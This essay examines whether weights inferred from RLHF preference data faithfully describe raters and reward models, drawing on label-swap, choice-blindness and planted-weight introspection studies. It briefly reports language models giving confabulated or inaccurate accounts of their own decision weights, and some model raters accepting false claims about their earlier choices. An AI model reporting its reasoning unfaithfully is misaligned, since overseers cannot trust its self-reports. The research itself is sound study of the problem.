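An account of the weights is faithful to the extent that it describes what produced the choices. Predicting them is not enough, because an analyst could predict nearly all of Ben's choices by wrongly assuming that he likes long answers. Researchers can score an account in several ways, but a wrong account can do well on any one of them.

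### Faithful to what?

An account can be faithful to the rater's reasoning, to the process that generated the labels, or to the reward model trained on them. The labeling process includes the rater, the instructions, the order of the responses, accidental clicks and the software that recorded the answers. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that UltraFeedback once had a scoring bug, and that the corrected ratings favored a different response in nearly half of all examples. An account that fit the original labels would therefore have badly misdescribed the judgments behind them.

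A reward model can also reflect preferences that are absent from the labels. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some comparisons. With half of them swapped, the labels contain no information about anyone's preferences, but one reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 when the labels were clean.

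The right target depends on how the weights will be used. A developer worried about what a chatbot will learn needs an account of the reward model, and can test it by querying the model as often as necessary. An auditor of a dataset needs an account of the label process. Anyone who wants to report what people value needs an account of the raters' reasoning, which is the hardest of the three to observe.

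### Whether stable weights exist

All of this assumes that raters have weights before anyone asks them to choose. Many psychologists think that people often construct preferences while answering. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment about two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between the programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the program that saved more lives.

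The relative weight of lives and money therefore depended on the form of the question. Slovic's explanation is that the more important attribute counts for more when people choose between options than when they match values, for example by naming the price that would make two cars equally attractive. If this applies to chatbot responses, pairwise comparisons will give a rater's top principle more weight than matching questions would. Neither set of weights is obviously the true one.

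Weights can also shift during a single decision. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate job features, choose between two job offers, and then rate the features again. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance of the features on which the chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.57. Ratings of how desirable each feature was also shifted in favor of the chosen job, but returned to about their original level within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. There is less evidence that the importance ratings, which are closer to weights, recovered. A week later, those that had fallen had risen only to 4.75, which was not a significant change.

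If weights shift towards whichever response is winning, the fitted weights are an average over many slightly different sets. That average may still be worth reporting. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference. They distinguish this from a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because inconsistent raters may also hold different views.

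The strongest version of the argument, that there are no weights to find, is hard to reconcile with the results in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). They had people make 100 choices between homes or movies described by nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. If people simply constructed new preferences for each choice, the correlations would not be this high. But each person answered in one session and in one format, so the results don't show that the same weights would appear a month later or in answers to matching questions. An account of someone's weights should therefore state the task and when they did it.

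### Reconstruction accuracy

Reconstruction accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that an account predicts correctly. It is the easiest score to compute, but it barely changes when the weights change. Suppose two weightings disagree on 20 of 1,000 held-out comparisons. They make the same predictions on the other 980, so their accuracies differ by at most 2 percentage points. If each is right about 70% of the time, the standard error of each accuracy is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/1000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points.

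Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* how little the weights can matter. He compared fitted weights with equal weights and with random weights that had the right signs. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the outcomes.

| Outcome | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
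| Students' first-year grades | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did best only for the diagnoses, which had data from 861 patients, while the other two rows come from 90 and 111 students. The mathematical reason for the result also applies to preference data, although Dawes's outcomes were not choices between two options. Different weighted sums of the same scores tend to rise and fall together. Dawes notes that $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80 even when $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated. For normally distributed differences, two raters with these weights would disagree on 20% of pairs. They would disagree on 10% if the two principles had a correlation of 0.63, as truthfulness and instruction-following do in UltraFeedback, and on 5% at a correlation of 0.9.

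A weighted sum can predict judgments well even when the process behind them isn't a weighted sum. In an experiment that Dawes cites, researchers gave ellipses values according to the formula $ij + jk + ik$, where the letters stand for size, eccentricity and grayness. No attribute has a fixed weight in this formula. For example, how much a larger size adds to the value depends on the other two attributes. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three attributes had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. Dawes borrows the term "paramorphic representation" for a model that simulates a judge without describing how the judge thinks.

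Researchers should compare every inferred weighting with a baseline that keeps the same signs but gives all the standardized scores equal weight. If the inferred weighting predicts preferences no better than this baseline, its accuracy is evidence for the list of principles and their signs, but not for the sizes of the weights. The baseline will sometimes be easy to beat, because equal weights work only when everyone agrees on the signs, and raters of chatbot responses often disagree about whether a feature is good or bad.

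Accuracy is also a poor measure of what a reward model has learned. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, but the preferred response changed in 11% of pairs. With half the labels swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of many responses worked no better than picking at random. The scores of the selected responses still rose as the number of candidates increased, which a developer could have mistaken for improvement.

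### Scoring on contested pairs

An analyst can learn much more from the 20 comparisons on which the two weightings disagree than from overall accuracy. Suppose the rater's choices match the first weighting in 15 of them and the second in 5. The overall accuracies differ by only one percentage point, which most people would ignore. But if neither weighting were better on such pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

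Twenty contested pairs are rarely enough to show which of two weightings is better. If the better one correctly predicts 60% of them, an analyst needs about 200 for a reasonable chance of detecting the difference. When 2% of random comparisons are contested, finding 200 takes about 10,000 labels. The analyst can collect far fewer labels by searching for contested pairs or writing them, ideally pairs on which the two weightings disagree strongly.

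The earlier weightings of (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) show how much the size of the gaps matters. When A is one point more concise and one point less cautious, and the noise scale is 10, the first weighting gives A a 92% chance of winning and the second gives it an 8% chance. A majority of three independent labels would then identify the right weighting 98% of the time. If the gaps are only a tenth of a point, the chances are 56% and 44%, and reaching the same accuracy takes about 290 labels.

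Contested pairs can show only that one account is better than another, and a third account might beat both. The choice of rival matters because almost any account would look good against an easily beaten one, such as random weights. A test of the claim that concision outweighs caution should use as its rival a weighting that fits the existing data and puts caution first.

### Recovering planted weights

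Real raters' weights are unknown, so researchers sometimes create a decision-maker with weights they chose and check whether a method recovers them. One inferred constitution failed such a test because it listed "stability and confidence" instead of a shirt color.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could report weights planted in them. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had random weights from −100 to 100 on five attributes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They then used the models' new choices to infer the weights the models were using, and asked the models for the weights in separate conversations.

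| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights inferred from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and weights inferred from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from models without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after training on examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row rules out common sense as the main explanation, because a model that only guessed what people usually want in a condo would have done as well without the fine-tuning. Training on correct reports also improved the models' reports about new characters, whose preferences nobody had planted. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

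These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models and gave the two main measurements separate names. Write $p$ for the planted weights, $\hat p$ for the weights inferred from the model's choices, and $\tilde p$ for the weights it reports. Then

$$\text{decision performance} = \text{corr}(\hat p, p), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \text{corr}(\hat p, \tilde p).$$

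A system can choose almost exactly as intended and still describe its own choices badly. An early version of the researchers' fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had a decision performance of 0.82 but a faithfulness of only 0.25. Later in the same training run, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its weights. Smaller models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to make the right choices, but the weights they reported correlated negatively with the weights they used.

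#### Accurate for the wrong reason

A report can also match the weights without coming from the process that uses them. Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it comes from that process, and suggest that some accurate models may be "correct confabulators". To look for grounding, they estimated how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to its reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones.

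Interventions supported this result. The researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behavior returned. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount. But similarity varied widely among the accurate models, so the method distinguishes groups better than individual models. It also requires access to the network's internals, so a developer could try something like it on a judge model but not on a human rater.

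#### What a high correlation can hide

Correlation is a risky way to compare weights. Suppose the true weights are (2, 1, −1) and the reported ones are (4, 3, 1). The correlation is a perfect 1 because each reported weight is exactly 2 higher than the true one, but the report turns a dislike of the third principle into a liking for it. Also, with only five attributes, a random report will have a correlation above 0.5 about a fifth of the time. Both studies reduced this effect of chance by using many characters. For a single rater, it's safer to compare the choices that the two sets of weights predict on specified pairs.

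#### Why success may not carry over to people

Planted weights are easy to recover for reasons that don't apply to human preference data. The planted characters add up five named, weighted attributes and consider nothing else. The prompt gives an exact number for each attribute, and the researchers vary the attributes randomly so that none is a proxy for another. In preference data, principles overlap, some are missing from the list, and a judge model estimates the scores.

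People may not use weighted sums. Morris and colleagues found that a full weighted sum best described only 40% of their participants. In the studies of homes, about half used a single attribute. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* (2026) analyzed choices between political candidates and warns that the weights its model infers cannot be directly interpreted in substantive terms. It also found that differences in strategy can affect conclusions about how important an attribute is to the whole group.

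A planted test is more useful when it keeps the real dataset's responses and scores and replaces only the labels, because this preserves the correlations between principles. The analyst chooses some weights, generates artificial choices from them, and runs the usual method. The analyst should then repeat the test with a priority order, a missing principle or uneven attention, to see whether the method still works when its assumptions are violated in each of these ways.

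A fair test has to include planted weights that the method's assumptions make unlikely. For duplicates such as "thorough" and "detailed", ridge regression would recover planted weights of 0.3 and 0.3 almost perfectly, but it would return the same answer if the analyst had planted 0.5 and 0.1.

Failing a planted test is strong evidence against a method, because real data are usually harder. Passing shows only that the method works when the test's assumptions hold.

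### Edits, reruns and explanations

Another test is to use the account to predict win rates after someone edits a response. The score is the difference between these predictions and the win rates observed in the experiments with rewritten responses. This test is harder than predicting ordinary comparisons.

The ellipse formula shows how a wrong account can still pass. Suppose all three attributes start at 1. Raising any one of them by a point adds 2 to the value, so a sum that gives each attribute a weight of 2 predicts every such edit correctly. But if size starts at 1 and the other two start at 0, raising size by a point adds nothing, while the same account still predicts a gain of 2. The edits should therefore start from many kinds of response, including poor ones.

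Stability across reruns is a weaker test. An account that changes whenever the analysis is rerun on the same data can't reliably describe anyone, but a method can also repeat the same mistake every time, as ridge does with duplicate principles. Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models learn from much of the same text. Clifford and colleagues found that judgments of whether a principle applies at all agreed 87.0% of the time across reruns of a single model and 82.8% of the time between models, so most of the disagreement between models also appears within a single model.

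Rerunning the analysis is different from asking the rater again. A rater whose answers change after a week may have weak preferences or none, and a faithful account would give wide ranges for that rater's weights. Consistent answers can still measure the wrong thing, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' example of a rater who always interprets "helpful" as "informative".

#### Agreement with the rater's own explanation

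Raters can explain choices they never made, so their agreement with an account of the weights doesn't show that it is faithful. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot responses and then justify each choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, the page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. Participants noticed the switch only 9% of the time. The same problem affects scores that rely on raters' explanations, such as the matches between learned features and written explanations in Community Alignment.

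In one case, a participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", but the justification page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Some other justifications still fitted the original choice, so people had not always forgotten their reasons. Failing to notice a swap shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence about the choice it is supposed to explain, but it doesn't prove that the first choice had no reason behind it.

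Language models used as raters can make the same mistake. Wu told 15 of them that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases while their original reasoning was still in the conversation. One of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it in 51.7% of cases when the conversation contained only its choice.

An account can also match a rater's explanation because both are based on the same wrong theory. Wu describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position. An account that attributed their choices to the quality of the fabric would have matched their explanations but been wrong.

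The Morris study is more encouraging. Its participants reported weights on nine listed attributes after 100 choices, while Wu's participants had to explain single choices between unfamiliar texts. The results may differ because people know their general priorities better than their reasons for a particular choice. Morris's participants were less good at describing how they combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

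To control for shared theories, Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for correctly guessing the weights. The people who had made the choices were more accurate, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for movies. An analyst could use the same control with preference data. If raters describe their own weights no better than strangers who have seen their choices, their agreement with an account adds little evidence that it is faithful.

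### A report card for one weighting

Every score misses something, so it makes sense to publish several together, with ranges. The proposal below is based on the evidence above, but nobody has yet shown that it works on real raters.

Suppose a company has several thousand comparisons by one rater, split equally among the three difference vectors in the earlier example. Response A wins 62%, 95% and 73% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives weights of 0.45 for helpful, 0.40 for concise and 0.15 for cautious. The first four rows of the table follow from those numbers. The results in the other rows are invented. The percentages in parentheses are 95% intervals.

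| Test | Result | What it says about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| All weightings that predict the right majorities | Helpful 0.33–0.50, concise 0–0.50, cautious 0–0.50 | Helpful is largest, and the order of the other two is open |
| Four link functions with constant noise | Concise 0.37–0.42, cautious 0.12–0.19 | Concise outweighs cautious if the noise really is constant |
| Accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons | 77% (74–79%), compared with 58% for equal weights | Equal weights are wrong, but every weighting in the first row scores 77% |
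| Planted weights | Exact with constant noise, but wrong by 0.25 on concise in one test with uneven attention | The fit is reliable only if attention is even |
| 60 contested pairs, concise against cautious | The concise response wins 68% (56–79%). The fit predicted 92% and its rival 8% | Concise outweighs cautious, but the fit exaggerates the gap |
| 100 edits that add a quarter of a point of concision | The edited version wins 66% (56–75%). The fit predicted 73% | The weight on concise is positive |
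| 100 edits that add a quarter of a point of caution | The edited version wins 62% (52–71%). The fit predicted 59% | The weight on cautious is positive |
| The same 100 pairs a week later | 74% identical answers (65–82%). The fit predicted 68% | No sign that the preferences are unstable |
| Scores from three judge models | Concise 0.33–0.44, cautious 0.12–0.24 | The order doesn't depend on the judge model |
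| The rater divides 100 points among the principles, twice | Helpful 40–45, concise 30–35, cautious 25 | The rater reports the same order |

The planted test and the contested pairs affect how the rest of the card should be read. If the noise scale is constant, the concise response should win between 83% and 95% of the contested pairs, depending on the link function. The observed range only goes up to 79%, so the noise probably isn't constant, or the list is missing something. That makes the narrow ranges in the second row unreliable, along with the estimate that concision matters 2.7 times as much as caution. The judge models' ranges have the same weakness because they come from the same kind of fit.

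The company can still combine the first row with the direction of the contested result. If the rater uses a weighted sum, the weight on helpful is between 0.33 and 0.50, concise between 0.25 and 0.50, and cautious between 0 and 0.33. The company could fairly report that, in forced choices between responses like these, the rater put helpfulness first, concision second and caution third. Only the last row of the card directly concerns the rater's reasoning, and it should count for less unless the rater also does better than an observer. A claim about the reward model would need a separate card with tests on the reward model itself.

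Averaging the rows into a single score would be a mistake, because good accuracy and stable reruns would then offset a failed planted test, even though they provide no evidence about what the method got wrong there. Losing to a rival on contested pairs should count against a weighting however well it does elsewhere. In this example, the contested pairs, edits and repeated questions require 360 new judgments, far fewer than the company had already collected.
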